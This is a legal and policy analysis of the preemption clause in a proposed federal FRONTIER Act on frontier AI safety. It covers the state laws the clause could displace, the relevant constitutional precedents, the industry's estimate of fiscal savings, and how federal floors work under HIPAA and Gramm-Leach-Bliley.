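Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act provides that no state or political subdivision, such as a city or county, "may adopt or enforce" a requirement "that imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area". The word "requirement" may cover more than statutes and regulations. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that "requirements" in a law on medical devices included the duties that courts enforce in negligence suits. But the savings clause in section 9(c) protects generally applicable law, which should preserve most negligence suits against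 AI developers.

Section 9(a) of the House of Representatives text defines the three covered subjects:

- **Transparency.** A developer's disclosures, to a state or anyone else, about how it manages catastrophic risk, how it tests for that risk, and the characteristics, training or deployment of a model where the disclosure relates to that risk.
- **Outside review.** Audits, evaluations and certifications by anyone other than the developer, where they concern catastrophic risk. This includes requirements to register, or to give a reviewer access to a model, its weights or its training data.
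- **Incident reporting.** A developer's reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, and about other events that bear on its potential to cause catastrophic harm.

All three subjects concern information about AI models. A state can also regulate what developers do with their models, for example by requiring a shutdown switch in every frontier model or banning the release of any model that fails a safety test. Section 9(a) lists neither rule, though it would cover a requirement that an outside party run the test. The Act could therefore displace a duty to publish a safety plan but leave in place a much more expensive duty to change the model.

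Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and makes this the exclusive means of doing so. But the exclusivity applies to officers and agencies "of the United States", and the section does not mention the states. A developer challenging a state shutdown rule would therefore have to argue implied preemption, on the ground that the rule obstructs the federal scheme.

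| State rule | Moratorium, House version (ten years) | Great American AI Act draft (three years) | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework | Barred | Barred | Barred, unless the word "new" protects it |
| AB 2013's training-data summaries | Barred | Barred | Probably stands, because the duty does not relate to catastrophic risk |
| A shutdown switch in every frontier model | Barred | Barred | Stands, unless a court finds implied preemption |
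| Portland's ban on facial recognition in shops | Probably barred | Stands | Stands |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Unclear | Unclear | Probably stands |

Whistleblower protection would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because section 9(a) covers disclosures and reports "by a developer", and an employee who goes to California's Attorney General against the company's wishes is not reporting for the company.

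New York's rule that large developers must register their owners and contacts is a closer case. Section 9(a) mentions registration "as a condition of" developing or releasing a model, which describes the New York rule well. But the phrase appears in the paragraph on outside review and applies to requirements that relate to "the mitigation of catastrophic risks". New York could argue that listing shareholders does not mitigate any risk and that registration involves no review of the developer.

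The same paragraph might also make it harder for states to check compliance with their surviving rules. If a state required developers to let its own experts test a model for catastrophic risk, a developer could argue that the state was demanding an evaluation "by a person other than its developer". The state would answer that courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a federal statute excludes governments.

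Utah's HB 286, which its sponsor plans to bring back in 2027, combines several of these duties. According to Broadband Breakfast, the 2026 version would have required public safety and child protection plans, required incident reports to a state office within 15 days, and let whistleblowers sue. If Utah enacted it after the FRONTIER Act, the Act would very probably preempt the safety plan and incident reporting requirements, but probably not the right to sue. The savings clause would protect the child protection plan requirement.

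### What "new substantive obligations" could mean

The word "substantive" probably covers what a developer must do or disclose, but not matters such as the form of a filing or the penalty for missing it. A state that punished developers for breaking the federal reporting rule could argue that it had added a remedy, not a new substantive obligation.

"New" is more difficult, since the bill does not say what an obligation must be newer than. The word has three plausible meanings:

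- **Later law.** An obligation is new if a state creates it after Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would stay in force, but states could not add to them.
- **Extra duty.** An obligation is new if it requires something that the FRONTIER Act does not. States could keep or pass laws that match the federal duties.
- **Any duty.** An obligation is new because state law creates it, whatever its date or content. Every state duty in the three subjects would fall.

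The choice between these meanings matters a great deal. Suppose Congress enacts the July text in mid-2027.

| State rule | Later law | Extra duty | Any duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day incident report, in force since 2026 | Stands | Probably stands, since California asks for less than the federal rule apart from a second recipient | Falls |
| Illinois's yearly audit, enacted in 2026 and starting in 2028 | Stands if the date of enactment counts | Falls in part, since the auditor also checks model reports and internal-use summaries | Falls |
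| A New York regulation of 2028 that requires a public account after each incident | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| A Massachusetts law of 2028 that copies the federal 72-hour rule | Falls | Probably stands | Falls |

The "later law" reading matches the ordinary meaning of "new". If a city bans new restaurants on a street, nobody expects the existing ones to close. Section 9(c) also gives this reading some support, because it refers to "substantive obligations" on developers without the word "new". A court would normally assume that the drafters had a reason for using the word in one subsection and omitting it from the next.

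Developers would argue that "adopt or enforce" covers laws already on the books, because "adopt" alone would be enough to bar future ones. But courts very rarely stop a legislature from passing a bill, so even a ban on only future laws needs the word "enforce" to have any practical effect.

The earlier draft also helps the states. Section 121 of the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from continuing a law in effect, which plainly covers existing laws. Seven weeks later, the same sponsors left those words out of section 9(b), and a state could argue that the omission was deliberate.

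The main problem with the "later law" reading is that the sponsors evidently did not intend it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, published with the July text, describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples. If "new" excluded all three, the clause would preempt none of the laws its sponsors named. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises a "uniform national standard" in place of a patchwork of state rules, which also suggests that existing state duties would be preempted.

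A judge might give these documents little weight, because Congress votes on a bill's text, not on a summary from a sponsor's office. Since *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust*, the Supreme Court has also relied on the plain wording of express preemption clauses. The "any duty" reading fits the sponsors' purpose best, but it makes the word "new" almost redundant, and courts try to avoid such readings.

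The "extra duty" reading gives the word a function and would spare developers from duties beyond the federal ones. It could also preempt much of the three state laws, since each requires some things that the federal bill does not. But Congress's stock phrase for this is "in addition to, or different than", and the drafters did not use it.

On the text alone, the states have the better argument for keeping laws that predate the Act. However, the sponsors' stated purpose strongly supports preempting those laws, and California's position would be less secure because the Ninth Circuit does not apply a presumption against preemption. Developers and states could therefore spend years litigating the meaning of a single word.

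Congress could easily avoid this by deleting "new", which would displace the existing laws, or by adding a date, which would protect them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act uses a date to preserve certain Massachusetts and California provisions as they stood on September 30, 1996.

### "AI models" and "developers"

Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties apply to frontier models and the companies that train them, but Section 9 refers more broadly to "an AI model" throughout. The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute that covers machine-based systems making predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a program that predicts which patients will miss an appointment could qualify.

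The breadth of "AI model" has little effect on transparency and outside review, because both subjects are limited to "catastrophic risk", which section 2 defines as a risk from a frontier model. A state rule on the accuracy of hospital software therefore falls outside both subjects.

The incident-reporting subject is not limited to catastrophic risk. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives the "material failure of a safety mitigation" as an example. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days. A car company that trains its own driving software is a developer under section 9(d), and a collision caused by the software is arguably a safety incident involving an AI model. Read literally, the clause could bar a state from imposing a new rule of this kind, even though the FRONTIER Act would not require the company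 to report the collision.

A court might avoid this result by relying on the subject's heading, "Frontier AI Incident Reporting", and on the examples of stolen weights and catastrophic harm. But the bill defines "frontier model" and uses it repeatedly elsewhere, so the use of "AI model" in section 9 looks deliberate. Replacing "AI model" with "frontier model" there would remove most of the problem.

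The definition of "developer" is similarly broad. Section 9(d) includes any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, for its own use or for someone else's, unless the entity is "solely a deployer". A bank is therefore a developer if it trains a fraud-detection model for its own staff, but not if it only buys access to a chatbot.

A company that only rents out computing power runs the data centers where other companies train their models, but does not build or own a model itself. State duties on such a company would not be obligations on "artificial intelligence developers", so section 9(b) would not bar them. A state could probably require it to verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. California's legislature passed such a rule in 2024 in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

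This may let states get the compute figure that section 9 would otherwise deny them. A state could ask the cloud company how much computing power a developer rented. The answer would be an estimate, because a customer may split its work among several providers or leave chips idle, but it would show roughly which training runs crossed the threshold.

Many frontier developers, however, train on computers owned by companies that also build AI models. Google and Microsoft, for example, sell cloud services and build models, so each is a "developer" under section 9(d). A duty to check customers' identities might still survive, since it is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk, but a duty to report customers' training runs to the state for safety reasons would be more likely to be preempted.

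State rules aimed at foreign customers could also conflict with federal export controls. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Can Congress address the clause to the states?

Section 9(b) is worded as an order to states, which Congress has no power to give. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) is the leading modern case on how such an order differs from valid preemption.

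A 1992 federal statute made it unlawful for states to "authorize by law" betting on sports. New Jersey repealed parts of its betting ban so that casinos and racetracks could take bets, and the sports leagues sued. The Supreme Court agreed with the leagues that the repeal amounted to authorization, but it struck down the federal provision for dictating what a state legislature could and could not do.

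The leagues had also defended the provision as ordinary preemption. The Court replied that a preemption provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private parties. The betting provision failed the second condition because it gave private companies no federal right to take bets and placed no federal restriction on them.

Section 9(b) would probably meet both conditions. Congress can regulate the development and sale of frontier models under its power over interstate commerce. A court can read the clause as giving developers a right, as the Court in *Murphy* read the airline statute. The Act also does not force state officials to help administer it, since an attorney general receives federal reports only after opting in.

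"Adopt" is the most doubtful word in the clause because it appears to forbid the legislative vote itself. But the airline statute uses a similar word, "enact", and the Court upholds that statute by looking at its effect on the airlines. A judge would probably treat section 9(b) the same way.

States would have a somewhat better argument about companies that train no frontier models, because the FRONTIER Act would not regulate them. A ban on state incident rules for these companies looks more like the betting provision. The argument would still probably fail. The airline statute was part of a programme to remove price regulation, and Congress may give a company freedom from state rules without imposing federal ones. The 2025 moratorium imposed no federal duties, so it would have depended on the same reasoning for every company it covered.

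### No time limit, and an uncertain future

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, contains no time limit, so its preemption would last until Congress changed it. Some press coverage gives the Act a three-year limit. Keith, for example, reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act" at the December panel. The three-year period comes from section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft. The two texts are easy to confuse because the same sponsors wrote both and reporters often describe them together.

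By early September, the House record showed only the July text's introduction and its referral to two committees. Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped to combine it with the bills from the rest of the draft and bring the package to a floor vote in December. The July text had gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

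The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, which Lau and colleagues put at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan's new version of the bill would make the preemption clause a floor and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

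Trahan would still need Republican votes. Ending debate on a Senate bill ordinarily takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats will have, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. President Trump's administration has asked Congress for broad preemption and light federal duties, almost the opposite of what she now proposes. If the current Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before it ends on January 3, 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it, with whichever preemption clause they can agree on.

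## Is one national rule better than separate state rules?

Supporters of preemption and defenders of state authority mostly agree that Congress should pass a law on frontier AI, but they disagree about whether state duties should continue afterward. The answer depends on how much the extra duties cost and how much they add to public safety. Only one of the three state laws has been in force long enough to produce any evidence. The most widely quoted number in the debate, a federal saving of $600 billion, has almost nothing to do with frontier reporting.

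### The case for a single rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere. It cannot easily build a separate version for Illinois, and its safety framework covers the model no matter who uses it. If California's rules lead a developer to change its safeguards, users in Ohio get the changes too, although they have no vote in California. The Constitution does little to prevent this. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Companies that object to one large state setting terms for the country mostly have to turn to Congress.

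The risks also cross state lines. Thieves who steal a model in California can use it against a power grid in Texas, and they may work for a foreign government. States have no foreign intelligence agencies and do not control exports. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the government had to improvise because Congress had given it no proper framework for such risks.

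Bullock also doubts that states can run complicated oversight programmes for out-of-state technology companies. Illinois's SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits. Developers will pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licences of those who approved everything. He notes that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a short framework in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

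Duplicate reports also create a security risk. A report on stolen model weights may describe the weakness that let the thieves in, so each additional office that stores it gives attackers another target. State confidentiality rules don't protect the reports from hacking, though they do prevent publication. The reports are also due in the first days of an emergency, when the developer's security staff have more urgent work than checking several legal definitions of an incident.

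Some opponents of broad preemption accept parts of this case. ARI (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, conceded that preemption would in principle give developers consistent rules and simpler compliance. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia went further at the December 2026 panel in Washington, where Keith reports that he wanted states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is close to the division in the FRONTIER Act's July text, although Fiefia's own bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents to Utah.

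But much of the case for one national rule supports a federal law, not a ceiling on state duties. The Commerce Department could hire experts, license auditors and write detailed rules while California kept receiving its own reports. Supporters of a ceiling need to show that the state duties do harm, or at least that their burdens outweigh their benefits.

### *Gobeille* and the cost of parallel reports

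The Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co.* (2016). Vermont required insurers and others who paid for health care to send their claims records to a state database, which the state used to study costs and quality. Liberty Mutual paid for its employees' care through its own health plan, which covered more than 80,000 people across all 50 states, only 137 of them in Vermont. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts processed the claims, and in August 2011 Vermont ordered it to hand over its files or face a fine of up to $2,000 a day. Liberty Mutual, worried partly about confidentiality, told Blue Cross to refuse and sued.

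Liberty Mutual relied on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, which preempts state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan". The Court held, by six votes to two, that ERISA displaced Vermont's reporting duty for plans like the company's. ERISA already required health plans to report to the Secretary of Labor, and the Court considered reporting central to a uniform national system. It warned that "differing, or even parallel" state rules could create wasteful costs, so a state could not save its rule simply by copying the federal one.

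Liberty Mutual did not have to prove that it had lost money. The law firm Steptoe points out that the possibility of inconsistent state laws was enough, and so was having to answer to several agencies, even if the laws matched. A SCOTUSblog commentary criticized the majority for relying on costs that "could" arise.

Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (2016) made the same complaint at greater length. Blue Cross already held the data and was sending Vermont similar records for other plans. The federal government, which supported Vermont, thought a substantial burden was neither obvious nor particularly plausible without evidence. Ginsburg also stressed that ERISA required reports to check whether plans were well run and solvent, while Vermont collected its data to learn how its residents obtained health care.

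Justice Breyer joined the majority but wrote in his concurrence (reproduced on FindLaw) that the Secretary of Labor could collect the data states needed, or let a state collect it. Justice Ginsburg replied that this left states dependent on "a federal agency's grace".

*Gobeille* gives developers no defence against the state frontier laws today, because no federal AI statute has a preemption clause like ERISA's. It would also give them little help if Congress created federal reporting duties without mentioning state law. The Affordable Care Act had added reporting duties for health plans, but provided that it did not preempt state laws unless they prevented its own application. The Court acknowledged that those duties might not preempt Vermont's database law, and rested its decision on ERISA's preemption clause.

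If Congress enacted section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, developers could make better use of *Gobeille*. The clause names incident reporting, so a court would not have to decide whether reporting was central to the Act. A developer could cite *Gobeille* to argue that even a state rule identical to the federal one is "new", because it adds the burden of answering to another agency. A state would reply that ERISA's clause covers every law that relates to a benefit plan, whereas section 9(b) covers only "new substantive obligations". That reply is strong because the Court in *Gobeille* was interpreting ERISA's unusually broad wording.

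In one respect, states would find AI reporting rules harder to defend against preemption than health data rules. In her dissent, Ginsburg accepted that ERISA could displace state reporting rules that serve the same purpose as ERISA's own. California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act both want incident reports to help prevent catastrophic harm. If a federal statute had a preemption clause as broad as ERISA's, even Ginsburg's reasoning would offer SB 53 little protection.

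The case is less persuasive as a guide to policy. Breyer worried that plans covering 93 million Americans might face 50 or more sets of rules. Only three states have frontier reporting laws, and very few companies train models large enough to fall under them.

### The case for state authority

The states' most obvious argument is that they acted and Congress did not. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, developers would probably have no general duty to report frontier AI incidents. The states also did much of the drafting for Congress. Bullock notes that the transparency section of the Great American AI Act draft copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word.

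States can test ideas before Congress applies them to the whole country. From 2028, Illinois will produce evidence on whether yearly audits find anything useful. If auditors are as lenient as Bullock fears, Congress can avoid making the same mistake. A federal ceiling that displaced the Illinois rule in 2027 would prevent this test, though a federal audit requirement would produce its own evidence.

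Speed also matters, because AI changes so quickly that a good rule from 2026 may be inadequate by 2028. New York amended the RAISE Act within about three months of its signing. Fiefia says "three years is a lifetime in AI", and Bullock is more concerned about the state laws that a three-year ban would prevent in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than about existing ones. He expects risks to become more obvious and states to pass laws that were politically unrealistic in 2026.

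But a federal agency can also revise its rules without waiting for Congress, so this argument is strongest against a statute that sets the details itself. Rapid state revision also burdens companies. Colorado delayed its AI Act and then replaced it, after businesses had spent two years preparing for the original.

The similarity of the three frontier laws also supports the states' case, because it limits the burden of leaving them in force. But nothing in the laws requires them to stay similar, and Illinois's already differs by requiring audits.

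### Who supports which position

The 203 state lawmakers who signed the June 2026 letter against the Great American AI Act draft came from both parties. State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) names Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, as the effort's leaders. Fiefia also signed, as did Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly.

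The letter, as published by ARI (2026), is mainly about harms to children, workers, artists and consumers. It warns that Congress would override state laws on models trained on child abuse material or copyrighted works, and on AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers. It also says the draft offered no federal framework to replace state protections. That criticism is fair for those subjects but not for frontier safety, where the draft included federal reporting and audit duties.

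The lawmakers did not mention catastrophic risk, incident reports or any of the three frontier laws, and they wrote five weeks before Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Their letter is therefore good evidence that lawmakers in both parties oppose broad preemption, but much weaker evidence of what the signers would think of a clause limited to frontier reporting.

The same caution applies to the other state campaigns, which objected to bans that went well beyond frontier models. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* describes a 2025 letter against the ten-year moratorium from 260 state lawmakers, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* reports similar opposition from the officials who enforce most state AI laws.

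On the other side, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter from January, asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a lasting national framework. The signatories argued that fragmented regulation threatened national security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has lobbied Congress and opposed individual state bills. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

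The frontier developers' positions have differed somewhat from those of the trade groups. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California's governor signed it, but said it would prefer a federal standard. In August 2025, OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. Both companies were willing to accept safety duties, and OpenAI mainly asked not to have to meet them several times over.

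### The $600 billion estimate

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. The figure has appeared in coverage of the preemption debate, including an S&P Global (2025) report on attempts to revive the moratorium.

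Extra tax revenue accounts for $561 billion of the total, or 94 per cent. Wagener calculated it in three steps:

1. He took a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise US economic output by 1.5 per cent by 2035.
2. He added this gain gradually to the official forecast of output, so that the economy was $659 billion larger in 2035.
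3. He assumed that the federal government would collect 17.3 per cent of the additional output, which comes to $114 billion in 2035 and $561 billion over the ten years.

Wagener misapplied the projection. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) compares an economy that uses AI with one that does not, and it does not study preemption. By crediting preemption with the whole difference, Wagener assumed that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if states kept their laws.

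Wagener's calculation assumes that state laws would push all of AI's benefits beyond the ten-year period, which is not plausible. Arnon cites a survey in which 26 per cent of workers used generative AI at work in the second half of 2024, when states were free to regulate it. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI are already 15 per cent more productive on average. Wagener himself wrote that state laws would delay "most" of the benefits, not all of them.

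A better calculation would multiply the $561 billion by the share of AI's gains that state laws would prevent. Wagener does not estimate this share, but elsewhere in the paper, when discussing federal contracts, he assumes that preemption would increase AI adoption by 20 per cent. In Arnon's model, the economic gain is proportional to adoption, so under that assumption keeping the state laws would reduce the gain by about 17 per cent (1 − 1/1.2).

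| Share of AI's economic gain that state laws prevent | Federal revenue lost, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent, as CCIA's calculation implies | $561 billion |
| 50 per cent | About $280 billion |
| 17 per cent, from CCIA's own adoption assumption | About $94 billion |
| 1 per cent | About $6 billion |

Other forecasts suggest that even the top row is too high for the effect of AI as a whole. In what he calls very preliminary work, Arnon estimates that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, by the centrist think tank Third Way, puts the reduction in federal debt at roughly $435 billion by 2035. Deficits depend on spending as well as revenue, so these figures are not exactly comparable with CCIA's. Still, repealing state AI laws seems unlikely to improve the budget more than AI as a whole would.

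Revenue is also hard to predict from output alone. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a Yale model in which a slow boost from AI barely changes federal revenue in 2030. With rapid growth of 3.3 per cent a year and a smaller share of income going to workers, 2030 revenue rises by $216 billion. Wagener's figure for 2030 is $47 billion. Even before accounting for preemption, that estimate could be much too high or much too low under different assumptions about AI's growth.

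The remaining $39 billion would come from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener multiplied the 15 per cent productivity gain by his 20 per cent increase in adoption, and applied the 3 per cent to $1.3 trillion of professional services. The calculation is right only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If half of them already used it, a 20 per cent increase would add 10 in every 100, and the saving would fall to about $20 billion. Wagener gives no source for the 20 per cent, and he assumes that contractors would pass on the whole saving to the government.

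Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same author, had put the total at up to $269 billion. The estimate more than doubled mainly because AI's contribution to output builds up each year in the later version. The estimated saving on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion.

Neither version covers frontier reporting. Wagener worries that state rules will stop businesses from adopting AI tools, for example because staff in California and Texas would have to use different versions of the same software. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not regulate the businesses that use AI, and they let a developer release a model without permission once it has published the required documents. The estimate therefore does not show what Congress would save by displacing these three laws.

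### What do the state frontier laws cost?

Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Supporters of preemption often use such totals to show how fragmented regulation has become. His count came from a list last updated on July 10, 2025, before any governor had signed a frontier law, so the 131 do not include SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's clause, nearly all 131 laws would probably survive, leaving most of the fragmentation in place.

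Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a similarly indirect figure, a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's SB 205 would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law, which Colorado has since replaced, concerned discrimination by AI systems and applied to many businesses that merely used them.

Suppose that the three state frontier laws covered 15 developers, and that each spent $5 million a year more on complying with them than it would on complying with a federal law. Over ten years this would cost the developers $750 million, about one-eighth of 1 per cent of CCIA's total. Both inputs are guesses, but even if each company spent ten times as much, the total would be only $7.5 billion. The companies would bear this cost themselves, and nearly all of them would be large, so the warning about heavy costs for smaller businesses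 that Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave at the December panel hardly applies here.

Data-breach law provides a longer record of parallel state reporting. California's notification law took effect in 2003, every state had one by 2018, and Congress has never passed a general replacement. The laws differ on what counts as a breach, whom a company must tell and how quickly. Companies track the differences and often work to the strictest deadline. This adds work and legal fees, but it has not stopped companies from operating nationally. The same history also supports the case for a single national rule, because it shows that one state's reporting rule can turn into 50 different ones in 15 years.

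Online privacy and safety laws can create worse problems. Schruers pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. A company cannot solve this by following the strictest rule, because the rules are strict about different things. The frontier laws do not yet conflict in this way, but they would if, for example, one state required developers to publish security details that another required them to keep secret.

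### What would change each side's mind?

Schruers told the panel that the industry wanted a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." Much of his complaint about frontier reporting would disappear without preemption if New York and Illinois accepted the same framework and incident form as California. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. If it did, he would leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between federal and state rules. The two men could probably agree on a single form more easily than on what should go in it.

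Bullock thinks most AI safety advocates would support or at least tolerate what he calls one-to-one preemption. Under this approach, Congress would replace state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports with a robust federal duty on each, and leave other state AI laws alone. The July text of the FRONTIER Act came much closer to this than the June draft, although its incident-reporting clause extends beyond frontier models.

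Better evidence on compliance costs should be available soon, because a developer that has complied with SB 53 throughout 2026 can measure what New York and Illinois add in 2027. If they add only a few weeks of legal work, supporters of a ceiling will have to rely on their arguments about security and about one state governing the rest. State authority will be much harder to defend if state offices give developers contradictory instructions, or if hackers steal an incident report from one of those offices.

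States would be most persuaded by a federal office that had hired technical staff, issued its rules and acted on the reports it received. Bullock, who favours a federal regime, doubts that the current Commerce Secretary would make one a priority. Congress could partly address this doubt by delaying preemption until the office was running.

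## How would a federal floor work, and who decides which state rule is stricter?

A federal floor lets states demand more than Congress does, but not less. This is simple for some kinds of law but harder to apply to reporting duties, because one rule can require faster reports than another while requiring less information and covering more companies.

### The November revision

The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 would have barred "new substantive obligations" on developers in three subjects, with no exception for stricter state rules. In Representative Trahan's section-by-section summary of November 19, "floor preemption" replaces that bar. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the new clause would keep more protective state laws and preempt weaker ones "to create a federal floor". Trahan had not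 released bill text by the end of November.

The revision would also raise the federal standard. Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, write that it would expand incident reporting. A higher floor displaces more state law, because a state rule that is stricter than the July text might be weaker than the November version.

Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists him first among the bill's sponsors. The bill is already before a committee, so Trahan cannot rewrite it on her own. She would have to introduce a new bill or persuade the committee to amend this one.

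Trahan's position has shifted since June, when an FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) promised "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". A floor keeps the multiple enforcers but not the single standard. The FAQ named the Clean Air Act as one of its models, and that Act is mostly a floor for factories, because states may set tighter emission limits than the federal government does.

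Like Trahan, Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, is working on a federal floor. His draft bill covers AI testing, audits and disclosure. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard", but he has since said he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling.

The summary leaves many details to the eventual text. Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question who would decide whether a state law is "more protective." It is also unclear what would happen to a state rule identical to the federal one, since it would be neither more protective nor weaker. Congress has written floors before, and those for medical and financial privacy differ in how they handle these problems.

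### HIPAA: courts decide, after the fact

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to federal privacy rules for hospitals, doctors and health insurers. The rules override a state provision only if it is "contrary" to them, and even a contrary provision survives if it protects medical privacy and is "more stringent".

A state provision is contrary if a hospital cannot comply with both laws, or if the state provision obstructs the purposes of the federal one. Many state rules are not contrary, so nobody has to decide whether they are more stringent than the federal rule. For example, federal rules give a hospital up to 60 days to tell patients about a breach of their records, while California gives it 15 business days. A hospital can comply with both by meeting the California deadline.

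For provisions that do conflict, the Department of Health and Human Services defines "more stringent" differently depending on the subject. A state law on sharing records with outsiders is more stringent if it restricts sharing that the federal rule allows, while a law on patients' access to their own records is more stringent if it gives them greater access. The department compares provisions on the same subject, so a state cannot make up for a weak rule on sharing with a strong one on access.

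A state rule does not need an agency's approval to count as more stringent. In 1999 the department proposed issuing advisory opinions on preemption, but it dropped the plan from its final rule the following year. It can exempt state laws from preemption on certain other grounds, such as preventing fraud. Otherwise, a hospital's lawyers decide for themselves, and a court reviews their decision only if somebody sues.

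Courts have decided some of these cases easily. Florida required nursing homes to give a dead resident's medical records to the resident's spouse and certain others who asked for them. In *OPIS Management Resources v. Secretary, Florida Agency for Health Care Administration* (2013), a federal appeals court held that HIPAA displaced the requirement because the state rule gave residents less privacy than HIPAA did.

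Courts in different states have reached different answers in other cases. When a patient sues for malpractice, the defendant's lawyers often want to speak informally to the patient's other doctors. In *Arons v. Jutkowitz* (2007), New York's highest court allowed such interviews to continue, provided the lawyers first obtained an authorization or court order that satisfied HIPAA. In 2008, about five years after hospitals became subject to HIPAA's privacy rules, Georgia's highest court held in *Moreland v. Austin* that HIPAA displaced state law on these interviews because it gave patients more control over their records.

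### Gramm-Leach-Bliley: an agency can decide in advance

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks and other financial companies to let customers opt out before sharing their personal information with most unrelated companies. It displaces only "inconsistent" state laws, and a state law that gives people greater protection does not count as inconsistent. Congress first had the Federal Trade Commission decide whether a state law gives greater protection, and later transferred that decision to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Any interested party can ask the Bureau for a determination, so a bank or a state does not have to wait for a lawsuit.

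North Dakota's banking commissioner asked the Federal Trade Commission whether the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act displaced a state law requiring banks to get a customer's consent before sharing information. The state law was stricter than the federal one, which only let customers opt out. In 2001 the Commission replied that the federal law did not displace the state's because a bank could comply with both. The Commission therefore did not need to decide which law gave greater protection.

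Companies have therefore learned little from the agency procedure about what "greater protection" means. The procedure does have the advantage of producing one answer for the whole country before anyone breaks the law. But it gives a federal agency power over state law, and the agency's leadership changes with the president.

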